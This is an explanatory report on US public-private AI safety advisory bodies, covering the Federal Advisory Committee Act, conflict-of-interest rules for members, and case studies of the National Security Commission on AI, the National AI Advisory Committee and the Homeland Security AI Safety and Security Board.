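# Public-private AI safety bodies in the United States: membership, legitimacy and conflicts of interest

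## How the US government takes advice from industry, and the rules that apply

Public-private AI safety bodies are the committees, research consortia and agreements through which the US government gets advice from outsiders on AI risks. Many of these outsiders are vendor members, meaning people who lead, work for or hold a large stake in a company that sells AI models, AI chips or cloud computing. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, was an early and prominent example. Others followed at the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the White House, which reached an accord with AI companies in September 2026.

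These bodies generally cannot make rules, but their advice can influence what the government buys, tests, lets companies export and eventually regulates. Vendor members' firms gain or lose money from these decisions, so arguments about the bodies tend to be about who sits on them, what members must disclose and how much the public gets to see. Federal law covers these points mainly through two statutes, one from 1962 and one from 1972. How much of that law applies depends on the legal form officials choose for the body and on a line in each member's appointment papers.

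### Why officials ask the companies

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. They own or rent the data centres the models run on, and they employ many of the specialists who understand how the models fail. They are usually the first to hear about misuse and malfunctions, because the users are their customers. Officials may want to know how much a model helps a hacker, or how much computing power next year's models will need. They could learn some of this by hiring staff and testing models, or could ask Congress to compel disclosure, but inviting the companies to a meeting is quicker. Academics, unions and civil-society groups know things that the companies don't, especially about people who are affected by AI without having chosen to be, but they rarely have access to unreleased models or incident logs.

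*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law review article that opposes most technology-specific legislation, draws on earlier legal scholarship to argue that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively. This is one reason they turn to experts in the industry they regulate. The same shortage makes the experts' advice hard to check. For example, an agency that cannot measure a model's hacking ability would struggle to notice when a company's estimate is skewed in its own favor.

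### Four legal forms

Officials have four main ways to bring the companies in.

| Form | Who creates it | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee created by Congress | Congress, by statute | Advise on a mandate that a president cannot cancel alone | Make rules or decide policy, unless its statute grants that power |
| Committee created by the President or an agency | The President, by directive, or an agency head | Start without new legislation and advise the officials who wanted it | Decide policy, as a rule, or continue past two years without renewal |
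| Research consortium under contract | A federal body and outside organisations, by agreement | Pool staff, equipment and data for joint research and testing | Bind anyone who has not signed |
| Voluntary accord | Officials and companies, by mutual promise | Obtain commitments without waiting for a law | Compel a company that declines or withdraws |

Advisory committees are by far the best-documented way the government takes advice from industry. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in the Congressional Research Service report *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 of them in the 2023 fiscal year. Statutes required 58% of them and presidential directives only 3%. How a committee was set up affects how long it lasts. A president can end a presidential committee by rescinding the order that created it, but no executive order can close a committee that a statute requires. In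 2019, an executive order directed agencies to close at least a third of the committees they had set up at their own discretion.

An agency that creates an advisory committee on its own authority must explain to the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees across the government, why the committee is essential and why an existing committee or a public hearing would not be enough. The President and Congress do not have to give GSA this justification when they create a committee.

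Consortia and accords serve different purposes from advisory committees. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, an outside organisation does joint research with a federal laboratory, and the contract sets out what each side contributes. An accord is a set of promises, backed mostly by concern for reputation and by whatever else the government can offer or withhold. But if officials use either arrangement to set up a panel of company representatives and ask it for joint recommendations, the panel may well be an advisory committee in law, whatever the arrangement is called.

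### The Federal Advisory Committee Act, step by step

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972. By then outside advisory committees had multiplied, their procedures varied, and the public could see little of what they did. *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (2011) reports that industrial interests had historically dominated committees on environmental policy, and that FACA was the first law to require balanced membership.

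The current U.S. Code chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022) covers any committee, board, council, task force or similar group that the President or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. It excludes groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, a covered committee may only advise, and federal officials must make the decisions.

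A committee may not meet or take any action until its charter is filed. The charter must state the committee's objectives and duties, the official it reports to, its expected cost and roughly how often it will meet. For an agency's committee, the charter goes to the agency head and the congressional committees with jurisdiction, with a copy to the Library of Congress. Most committees expire after two years unless the President or the agency renews them, though Congress can set a different term by statute.

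The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its viewpoints and for the work it has to do, but gives no formula. It does not cap industry seats, reserve seats for consumers or workers, or prescribe a method of appointment, so an agency may invite public nominations or pick members itself. GSA has asked agencies to write a membership balance plan for each discretionary committee, covering the points of view they want and how they will find candidates. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that GSA only recommends such a plan for committees created by statute or presidential directive, and that Congress or the President considers balance when drafting the founding document. When the President creates a committee, the person receiving the advice is therefore also the main judge of whether the advisers are balanced. Challengers have taken the question of balance to court, with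 mixed prospects.

FACA also requires appropriate provisions to assure that neither the appointing authority nor "any special interest" inappropriately influences a committee's recommendations, which should reflect its independent judgment. Covering both is sensible, because a company can pressure a committee and an official can choose members to get a particular answer. The Act does not specify what counts as an appropriate provision. Both this duty and the balance requirement appear in a section addressed to Congress when it writes legislation, and they extend to presidents and agency heads "to the extent they are applicable", which leaves some room for argument.

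The committee must give timely notice of each meeting in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The GSA rule in force in March 2024 required 15 days' notice. Anyone interested may attend, appear before the committee or file a statement, subject to reasonable rules. A designated federal officer must chair or attend every meeting and can adjourn it in the public interest. The officer also approves the agenda, except for presidential committees.

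The President or the agency head may close part of a committee's meeting for reasons allowed by federal open-meetings law, including to protect classified or confidential business information. Either could easily come up in a discussion of AI. The decision and the reasons for it must be in writing, and a committee that closes sessions must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

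Finally, the committee must keep detailed minutes of who was present, what they discussed and what they concluded, and its chair must certify them. The public can inspect the committee's reports, drafts, working papers and transcripts, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. Access to the drafts is probably the most useful part of these rules for an outsider trying to work out whether a recommendation began with a vendor member.

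### The ways out

All of this applies only to a group that counts as an advisory committee, and there are several lawful ways not to be one.

Advisory committees can do some of their work in private through subgroups. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) covers "any subcommittee or other subgroup", but only if officials set it up or use it to obtain advice for the government. A 2001 rule from the General Services Administration (GSA) therefore treated a subcommittee as outside the Act if it reported to a parent committee and not directly to a federal officer. This lets a handful of members draft recommendations in private and bring them to the full committee for public debate. How much this matters depends on whether the full committee really debates them. The same rule did not count a gathering as a meeting if members only collected information or drafted position papers. GSA reissued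 its committee rules in December 2025 as part of a deregulation package, *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities*.

Congress can also exempt a body from the whole Act or from a single requirement, such as open meetings or the two-year limit. Committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve are exempt. On national security grounds, the Director of National Intelligence can exempt committees that advise the Director's office. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences also fall outside the Act's definition. However, an agency may use their advice only if no agency managed or controlled the committee, and if the academy published the names and short biographies of its appointees and let the public comment.

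The Secretary of Homeland Security has broader power over advisory committees than most cabinet members. Under 6 U.S.C. § 451, the Secretary may create a committee and exempt it from FACA without giving a reason. The Secretary must still announce the committee, its purpose and its members in the *Federal Register*, and the committee ends after two years unless the Secretary extends it. The department used this exemption for its 2024 AI safety board.

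FACA also does not apply to groups that give no collective advice. In the 1980s, GSA already excluded meetings held to exchange facts and meetings that a group requested to present its views to an official, according to *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an agency that studies federal procedure. The 2001 rule also excluded groups that officials assemble to hear individual advice. A cabinet secretary can therefore meet with ten chief executives and ask each for an opinion without FACA applying. If the secretary asks them to agree on a recommendation, FACA generally applies. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish ten similar opinions from one shared recommendation.

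The Federal Advisory Committee Act may not apply when an agency's contractor convenes the group that gives advice. The legal sourcebook *Federal Advisory Committee Act* summarises a 1999 case in which a consultant working for the Environmental Protection Agency convened an expert panel, as its contract required, and the agency had a say over the members. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency had neither "established" nor "utilized" the panel. The General Services Administration interprets "utilized" to mean that the government actually manages or controls the group, so listening to its advice is not enough.

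Ethics law can apply to members of an advisory group even when FACA does not cover the group. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined a departmental task force that was outside the Act and so did not need to have balanced membership or give the public access. The department still treated the members as special government employees and granted them conflict-of-interest waivers. GAO found this appropriate but thought the department should have settled the members' status sooner.

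### Two kinds of member

FACA contains no conflict-of-interest rules for committee members, as ACUS explains in its guide, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*. Such rules come from criminal law, and whether they apply to a member depends on how the government appointed that person.

A special government employee serves for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay, and is supposed to give their own best judgment on the government's behalf. These members file financial disclosure statements and fall under most of the conflict rules for federal staff. A representative member speaks for an outside interest, such as a company, an industry or a union. Because representatives are not government employees and the government expects them to be partial, agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest. If the founding document does not specify which kind each member is, agency officials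 decide, using guidance from the Office of Government Ethics on such matters as whether the member is paid and whether they speak for the government.

The main provision for special government employees is 18 U.S.C. § 208, which makes it a crime for them to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The financial interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner or employer count as the employee's own, as do those of a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job.

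The prohibition in 18 U.S.C. 208 covers only a "particular matter". The ethics office's *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a matter as particular if it focuses on specific persons or on a "discrete and identifiable class" of them. A rule for meat-packing plants alone is particular, but a safety rule for every employer in the country is not. Broad health-care reform is not particular either, but a limit on prescription drug prices within it is, because it affects pharmaceutical companies. For the prohibition to apply, the matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest, though the size of the gain or loss is irrelevant.

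An official can waive the prohibition for a named person. The ordinary waiver, in section 208(b)(1), requires a written finding that the person's interest is not so substantial as to be likely to affect the integrity of their services. A second waiver, in section 208(b)(3), is open only to special government employees on FACA committees, though the Homeland Security statute extends it to that department's exempt committees. For this waiver, the appointing official reviews the member's disclosure report and certifies that the need for the member's services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest", so the official can waive even a very large conflict if the need is greater.

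### One chief executive, appointed twice

Suppose the chief executive of an AI chip company owns $500 million of its stock and joins a FACA committee. The committee's agenda covers whether the government should spend more on university AI research, what a new export rule for advanced AI chips should contain, and whether a national laboratory should buy the company's chips.

In the first case, the chief executive is appointed as a special government employee and files a disclosure report covering their stock and their family's relevant holdings. These reports are usually confidential for part-time advisers. The chief executive could probably take part in the research item because it concerns broad spending policy, though a recommendation to spend most of the money on chips would bring it closer to a prohibited conflict of interest.

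The export rule is different because it focuses on an identifiable class of companies. The chief executive has two interests in it, the job and the stock. An exemption in the ethics regulations covers the job. It allows a committee member to work on a matter that affects his or her employer only as one of a class, and the Department of Health and Human Services describes it as the most significant exception for such members. The exemption does not apply if the matter has a "special or distinct effect" on the employer. In an example the regulation gives for a neighbouring exemption with the same phrase, a jet-propulsion grant has a distinct effect on an employee's university because it is one of only two or three likely to win. An ethics official might well reason the same way about an export rule if one company makes most of the chips it would cover.

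The stock is a bigger obstacle because the employment exemption does not cover it. In a similar example in the regulation, an engineer at a defence contractor sits on a committee about laser-guided missiles and owns $20,000 of the employer's stock. The stock, unlike the job, is a bar unless the engineer gets a waiver or qualifies under a separate exemption for small holdings. For rules affecting a whole industry, the 2009 edition capped that exemption at $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them. The chief executive's holding is 20,000 times the $25,000 limit, so he or she must stay out of the export item unless granted a waiver.

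The laboratory's purchase is the simplest item. It involves a specific company, so the employment exemption does not apply, and the chief executive must step aside or obtain a waiver. The Justice Department similarly concluded that members of a Defense Department committee, who were special government employees, could not take part in particular matters in which their employers had a financial interest unless they had a waiver.

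An ordinary waiver looks implausible for a stake of this size, because the appointing official would have to find that $500 million was unlikely to affect the member's integrity. A committee waiver is possible, because the official may consider how unusual the member's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone comparable without a conflict, as well as the value of the stock. Finding such a person could be difficult in AI chips, since many of the people who know the industry best own part of it. The official must grant the waiver before the member acts and can limit it, for example by allowing work on the export rule but not on the purchase. For presidential committees, the White House Counsel decides.

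Members of the public can get a copy of either kind of waiver from the agency, with some information withheld, but they have to know to ask. In July 2024 the Office of Government Ethics announced a plan to list recipients of (b)(1) waivers in its online collection. The announcement did not mention the committee waiver.

If the same chief executive is instead appointed as a representative of the chip industry, Section 208 no longer applies. Unless the agency adds its own restrictions, the executive files no disclosure report under the ethics laws and may take part in all three discussions without a waiver, even though the stock, the company and quite possibly the advice are the same. FACA's rules on balance, notice and records still apply because they govern the committee itself.

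The representative label makes clear that a member speaks for an interest, and a committee of open advocates from different sides may be more honest than one of experts who claim a neutrality they don't have. But this works only if people with opposing interests hold enough of the other seats, and the label doesn't show the size of a member's personal stake. A reader of the committee's report would learn that someone spoke for chip makers, but not that a change in the export rule might be worth tens of millions of dollars to that person. The same official may also pick the member, choose the member's label and grant the waiver, which is awkward because FACA warns against undue influence by that official.

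### Capture, and three tests of legitimacy

Regulatory capture occurs when public policy is steered away from the public interest and toward the interests of the industry concerned. In the best-known version of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson combines this with Mancur Olson's account of collective action. A poorly designed technology rule can bring large gains to a few established companies and spread its costs thinly over everyone else, so the companies have much more reason to organise than the public does. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should write fewer laws aimed at particular technologies. One could accept this explanation and conclude instead that agencies need more expertise of their own.

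Stigler was writing about regulation, and advisory committees don't regulate anyone. If a committee is a channel for capture, its influence comes before regulation, through the options that officials see, the definitions they borrow and the risks that never reach the agenda. The definition of capture also has two parts, which need separate evidence. A majority of vendor members on a committee shows that industry has access. To show capture, a critic also needs some reason to think that the committee's advice changed policy, and that it moved policy away from the public interest, since industry and the public sometimes want the same thing.

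Legitimacy is a broader idea. It means the grounds on which people affected by a body can accept its advice, even if they dislike its conclusions. Three tests cover most of what critics and defenders argue about.

- Representation concerns who has a seat, who chose them and which affected groups are missing. Counting vendor members is a start, but a count ignores who chairs the committee and who writes the drafts.
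- Procedure concerns how the body works, including whether it gives notice, meets in public, keeps records, and makes its members disclose their interests and step aside where they have a conflict.
- Results concern whether the advice was sound and whether it did any good. That means looking at what the body recommended, what the government did with it and how the recommendations held up.

FACA has a fair number of rules on procedure and some looser ones on representation, but few that deal with results. Within a year of a presidential committee's public report, the President must tell Congress what the government proposes to do about the recommendations or why it will do nothing. GSA also reviews each committee annually to see whether it still serves its purpose, but neither requirement tests whether the advice was right.

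A body can pass one test and fail another. A closed meeting of chip executives might produce excellent advice on chip supply, while a balanced public committee might produce only vague recommendations. People also weigh the tests differently. An official facing an urgent security problem may care mostly about results, but a group with no seat has little reason to trust a result it had no chance to contest. Poor representation and closed meetings make capture easier to achieve and harder to detect, but they are only circumstantial evidence of it, because capture is a claim about policy outcomes.

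## Two bodies created by Congress: the National Security Commission on AI and the National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created both the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) and the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), so no president could cancel either one by order. The NSCAI was a temporary commission of 15 members who met in private for its first year, under a chair with large private investments in AI. The NAIAC is permanent, began in 2022 with 27 members, and held its first meeting in public. Its statute lists the kinds of organisation its members should come from, and comparing the two bodies is a rough test of whether such a list makes a difference.

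### How the commission got its members

Congress created the commission in the defence act of August 2018 and asked it to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its national security and defence needs. Ethics was one of nine subjects the commission had to consider, but Congress took for granted in the mandate that the goal was to advance the technology. The commission received $10 million from Defense Department funds, though it was not part of the department.

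Judge Trevor McFadden (2019), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, described how the commission's members were appointed. The Secretary of Defense appointed two commissioners and the Secretary of Commerce one. The chair and the senior minority member of six congressional committees each appointed one of the other twelve, which gave the two parties equal shares of the congressional picks. But because fourteen people chose the fifteen members, nobody was responsible for the balance of the whole group.

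The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC, a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and open government, lists the commissioners as of December 2019. Four worked for large cloud companies. Andrew Moore was head of Google Cloud AI, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs, Andy Jassy was chief executive of Amazon Web Services, and Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle. The chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and former executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet.

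Schmidt's vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defence. Most of the others were former officials, investors or senior figures at universities and research institutes, including the chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the intelligence agencies. No commissioner came from a union, and the closest to a civil-society member was Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator with a fellowship at the Open Society Foundation.

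Schmidt remained a technical adviser to Alphabet until 2020, according to *Eric Schmidt*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. Counting him, the commission had five vendor members out of 15.

### Schmidt's investments

Critics have paid more attention to Schmidt's private investments than to his history at Google, which was public knowledge. The Revolving Door Project reports that Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm he co-founded, put at least $150 million into Rebellion Defense, which makes military AI software. It also reports that the firm invested in companies that received multi-million-dollar federal contracts while Schmidt chaired the commission and the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology.

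Another watchdog, the Tech Transparency Project, found a different kind of conflict. Its *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* lists a $17 million investment that Schmidt's private foundation made in 2019 among his connections with Chinese AI. At the time, he was publicly warning that China was using AI to advance an "autocratic agenda".

*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, summarises another outlet's finding that Schmidt's venture funds, and others in which he had a stake, had made at least 57 AI investments. A portfolio that broad stands to gain from almost any recommendation that the government spend more on AI, whoever wins the contracts.

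None of this is unlawful in itself. Congress made the commissioners federal employees, which brought them under the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, and Schmidt filed a 38-page disclosure form. But the statute covers only "particular matters", and a national AI strategy is probably too broad to be one. A narrower recommendation, such as subsidies for chip makers, would have been harder to reconcile with the statute. Schmidt could therefore have followed every rule and still chaired discussions of policies that would raise the value of his holdings. His compliance is a plausible defence, but it doesn't answer critics who object to what the rules allow.

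The public had no good way to check. EPIC notes that the form declaring Schmidt's interests was far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, and that the government withheld all of its contents when EPIC asked for the commission's records. Outsiders could learn only how many pages it had.

After the commission closed, Schmidt, Work and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, which EPIC calls a privatised version of the commission. Fortune (2025) reported that Schmidt still chaired the project and was its major funder. Neither FACA nor the freedom-of-information law covers a private group that offers officials advice on its own initiative, so the project can promote ideas similar to the commission's without opening its meetings or files to the public.

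### EPIC's lawsuit

EPIC asked the Defense Department in February 2019 and the commission in September 2019 for the commission's records and access to its meetings, then sued later that September. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, and EPIC alleged that the commission had published no notices, agendas or minutes for the meetings. EPIC relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records that an agency already has, and on FACA, whose duties on meetings and records apply without a request.

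The government first argued that FOIA did not apply because the commission was not an "agency". McFadden rejected this in December 2019, mainly because FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch" and Congress had described the commission in nearly the same words. In 1990 an appeals court had applied FOIA to a nuclear safety board because the board's statute used this language. The government replied that the commission lacked the "substantial independent authority" courts expect of an agency, but McFadden held that this test is decisive only for units inside the White House. He also pointed out that the same defence act set up a cybersecurity commission and exempted it from FOIA, but did not exempt the AI commission.

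Having lost on whether the commission was an agency, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that too in a second opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Several earlier cases had treated the two categories as mutually exclusive. McFadden read them as ruling out, at most, advisory committees that are also agencies with substantial authority of their own, such as the power to make binding decisions. Since 1974, FOIA has defined agencies more broadly, to include bodies like the commission that only review and recommend. Such a body can be both an agency under FOIA and an advisory committee under FACA, so it must produce existing records on request and announce its meetings in advance.

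The government also argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, so the commission fell under FACA's exclusion for all-employee groups. McFadden found that they were neither permanent nor part-time. Their jobs lasted only as long as a temporary commission, and they all had other work. The full group met roughly every other month, so he classed them as intermittent employees. He quoted a 1993 appeals court warning that FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if an agency could appoint private citizens as government employees for two days and then claim the exclusion. A ruling for the government on this point could have affected many more committees, because officials might have been able to close the meetings of a panel of chief executives by putting the executives on the federal payroll.

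EPIC won this part of the case on narrow grounds. Another judge in the same court had concluded in 2019 that FACA itself gives outsiders no right to sue. McFadden also dismissed EPIC's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging agencies, because the commission had too little power to meet that law's narrower definition of an agency. That left mandamus, an order compelling officials to carry out a clear legal duty. McFadden ruled that EPIC was entitled to this order and that the commission had to follow FACA's rules on meetings and records. The wording of the commission's statute closely matched FACA's, which helped EPIC show a clear duty. A challenger relying on a vaguer statute might not be able to do so.

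### What the records contained

The commission released records to EPIC in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021. The first batch, of 105 pages, included an email exchange about a footnote in the commission's interim report that sharply criticised the European Union's data protection law. The commission had removed the writers' names. Later batches included papers from the closed meetings of 2019 and an internal report on China. The report described the "draconian" consequences of China's AI surveillance, but called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. An outside presentation recommended AI tools for screening job applicants.

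Emails from Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Moore and Schmidt came in the last four batches, from November 2020. EPIC's summary of the releases does not trace any recommendation to a vendor member, and the only drafting exchange it describes has the names removed. The case established that the commission had to be open, but it did little to settle whether the companies had shaped the advice.

The 2020 ruling led the commission to hold public meetings, and it approved its final report on March 1, 2021. EPIC and the government settled the case that July (Bloomberg Law, *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved*, 2021), and the commission's mandate ended in October.

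### How much of the commission's advice became law

Congress acted unusually quickly on the commission's advice. The defence act that became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the commission approved its final report, adopted many of the commission's recommendations for speeding up the Defense Department's use of AI. The act also made the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the deputy secretary.

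The way Congress chose the commissioners probably helps explain this speed. The legislators who picked most of them included the leaders of the armed services committees, which write the annual defence act. This also makes the commission's influence harder to judge, because those legislators may have wanted the same measures anyway and chosen people likely to endorse them.

The final report recommended more safeguards than one might expect from a commission with so many vendor members. According to EPIC, the commission called for mandatory risk and impact assessments of AI used by the federal government, an independent auditor for AI systems, and a bigger role for the government's privacy and civil liberties board. It also proposed a task force to recommend legal restrictions on the use of AI. EPIC objected that the commission had neither asked Congress to enact any substantive limits nor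 endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons.

Leaving the limits to a later task force suited companies that sell AI to the government. But the commission was set up to strengthen national defence and had a former deputy secretary of defence as vice chair, so it might well have deferred the limits even if none of its members had come from those companies.

Schmidt's personal influence also makes the commission's own influence harder to judge. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* reports that he and his "proxies" played a major role in shaping the law that subsidises American chip making, and that the law could directly benefit his investments. His money, contacts and network of organisations did not depend on the commission, so the commission should not get credit for everything he achieved in Washington.

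### A statute with a list of members

The January 2021 defence act also contained the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up NAIAC. Under the section of that law covering the committee, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the Secretary of Commerce appoints every member. Members must bring "broad and interdisciplinary expertise and perspectives", including from universities, companies in diverse sectors, federal laboratories, and nonprofit and civil-society groups. The law specifically mentions civil rights and disability rights organisations. Members must also represent different parts of the country. Before choosing them, the Secretary must seek and consider recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientists, and the defence and law enforcement communities.

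The list is fairly detailed, but it doesn't cap company seats or guarantee a minimum for anyone else. Congress was stricter in the next section of the same law, which requires a 12-member task force on shared computing for AI research to have four members each from government, universities and private organisations. NAIAC's statute also doesn't specify whether members are special government employees or representatives, so it doesn't settle how far the conflict-of-interest rules apply to them.

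NAIAC has a much wider brief than the commission had. Its 13 topics include American competitiveness, progress toward artificial general intelligence, workers who lose their jobs to AI, and legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law. It must also have a subcommittee on law enforcement, whose subjects include bias in facial recognition. NAIAC operates under FACA, but Congress exempted it from the usual two-year expiry.

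The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee in April 2022 and said that the public had nominated them. They would serve three-year terms, and the Secretary could appoint them to a second consecutive term. The committee had no members in January 2022, when its first report to the President and Congress was due.

The table compares the first NAIAC roster with the commission's, going by each member's main affiliation. It counts Schmidt under his ties to Alphabet.

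| Affiliation | NSCAI, December 2019 | NAIAC, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell AI models, AI chips or cloud computing | 5 | 6 |
| Other companies and investors | 3 | 6 |
| Trade associations | 0 | 1 |
| Universities and research institutes | 5 | 7 |
| Foundations and other nonprofits | 1 | 6 |
| Unions | 0 | 1 |
| Former officials with no employer listed | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 27 |

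NAIAC's six vendor members came from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic. They held 22% of the seats, compared with 33% for vendors on the commission. The difference depends on which companies count as vendors. Salesforce, Workday, SAS and DataRobot, which all sell software with AI in it, also had seats. Including them raises NAIAC's vendor share to 37%, slightly above the commission's.

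Some of the other labels are also imprecise. Two of the remaining companies, Credo AI and Parity, sold services for checking or governing AI systems, so stricter rules could have helped their business. Bajraktari, one of the nonprofit members, had run the commission's staff before moving to the project that Schmidt funds. The chair, Miriam Vogel, came from the nonprofit EqualAI, and the vice chair, James Manyika, came from Google. No one on the roster worked for a disability rights organisation or a federal laboratory, although the statute names both.

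### What NAIAC recommended

NAIAC was much more open than the commission. The public could watch its first meeting by webcast, and its official meetings page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists 22 meetings by September 2024. In its second year it held public sessions nearly every month, according to its *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024).

NAIAC also produced a lot of advice, with 14 objectives and 24 proposed actions in its first annual report alone (NAIAC, 2024). Its later recommendations included public summary reports on the use of high-risk AI, privacy protections to safeguard civil rights in government, and more authority and money for agencies to buy AI responsibly (NAIAC, *National AI Advisory Committee*, 2025).

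In late January 2025, just after President Trump returned to office, the committee voted for ten more recommendations. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) describes them and mentions no opposition to the vote. The recommendations included a national AI literacy campaign, support for workers at risk of losing their jobs to AI, and a task force to help small businesses use the technology. The committee also wanted an AI testing and assessment scheme modelled on FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services.

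The Act that founded the committee was part of a defence bill that Trump vetoed and Congress passed over his veto on January 1, 2021. The committee's draft, NAIAC (2025), incorrectly told Trump that he had created the committee himself by signing the Act in December 2019.

Parts of the 2021 defence act can be traced to the commission, but it is hard to trace any law or executive order to NAIAC. The committee's January 2025 list also suggests limited influence. After nearly three years of meetings, the committee was still asking the White House for full staffing and resources for the National AI Initiative Office, which it is required by statute to advise. It also asked for more money and a firm legal basis for the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. In June 2025 the department removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

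### Still on the books

The first members' terms ended in spring 2025 unless the Secretary renewed them. The law firm Akin (2025) noted in its August–September newsletter that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was looking for new members. NIST provides the committee's administrative support. In July 2026, its web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* still invited nominations but listed no upcoming meetings. According to the page, members might be asked for advice on topics in the administration's AI Action Plan. The page did not name the current members, and readers had to request the list by email.

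NAIAC continues in law without renewal, but its statute sets no minimum number of meetings and requires only a report at least once every three years. A Secretary who has no use for the committee can therefore leave it idle for long periods. Congress may revisit the arrangement. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's charter for a January 2026 hearing, said that the hearing would inform legislation to reauthorise the National AI Initiative Act.

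### Did the membership rules matter?

NAIAC had a wider mix of members than the commission. Nonprofits and a union held seven of its 27 seats, while the commission had one comparable member out of 15. The statutory list may not have been the reason. Its wording would have allowed many more company seats, and the Biden administration might have chosen much the same people without the list. Alondra Nelson, the head of the White House science office, stressed ethical development and civil rights when she welcomed the appointments.

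The number of people making the appointments may have mattered more than the list. One Secretary choosing all 27 members can notice that a group is missing and add someone, which fourteen people filling their own seats cannot easily do. But one Secretary can also tilt the whole committee. Seeing whom a different administration appoints under the same wording would test the list better, which is one reason the unpublished roster matters.

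The two bodies' advice differed mostly in subject, and their mandates explain much of the difference. Congress asked the commission about defence, and asked NAIAC about jobs, rights and competitiveness among other things. Where their work overlapped, their advice was fairly similar, and both wanted more checks on the government's own use of AI and more public money for AI work. None of NAIAC's January 2025 recommendations that FedScoop describes would directly restrict what an AI company may sell to private customers, and EPIC had criticised the commission for avoiding binding limits. Vendor members may have kept such limits off both agendas, but committees seeking broad agreement may also avoid them whoever their members are, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

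The commission had a narrower membership than NAIAC but more effect on the law. It advised legislators who had chosen most of its members and who had a defence bill to pass every year. NAIAC mainly advised the White House, where a new administration took over before the committee's first members had finished their terms.

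## The Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 to 2025

The AI Safety and Security Board began advising the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure in spring 2024. Its 22 initial members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. President Biden had ordered the board's creation, and Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had chosen all its members. Congress had no role in creating it, so it had little protection when both men left office in January 2025.

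### The mandate and the exemption

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, *EO 14110*, directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an advisory committee of AI experts from companies, universities and government. The committee was to advise on security, resilience and incident response where critical infrastructure uses AI. The department divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, transport, agriculture, health care, finance and information technology.

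Biden was willing to impose some rules in this area. The same part of the order called for AI safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, then gave White House officials 240 days to take steps towards making appropriate parts of them mandatory. Those guidelines were separate from the board's work and were meant for the companies that run pipelines and power grids, not the ones that sell them AI. Another part of the order, however, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training activities and safety-test results to the government.

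Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, set the board's rules in April 2024. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), a notice in the *Federal Register*, allowed up to 35 members, with two-year terms that the Secretary could renew twice or end at any time. The same official appointed the members, chaired the board without a vote, chose its vice chair and received its advice.

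Mayorkas also used his power to exempt the board from FACA. The law did not require him to give a reason, but the notice cites "the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved". That is a good reason to close some discussions, such as how AI might help to shut down a power grid, but a weaker one for a complete exemption, because FACA already allows closed sessions on sensitive matters. The main effect was that the board did not have to announce its other meetings or keep minutes that the public could inspect. The department promised a balanced membership in the notice, but nobody could use FACA to enforce that promise.

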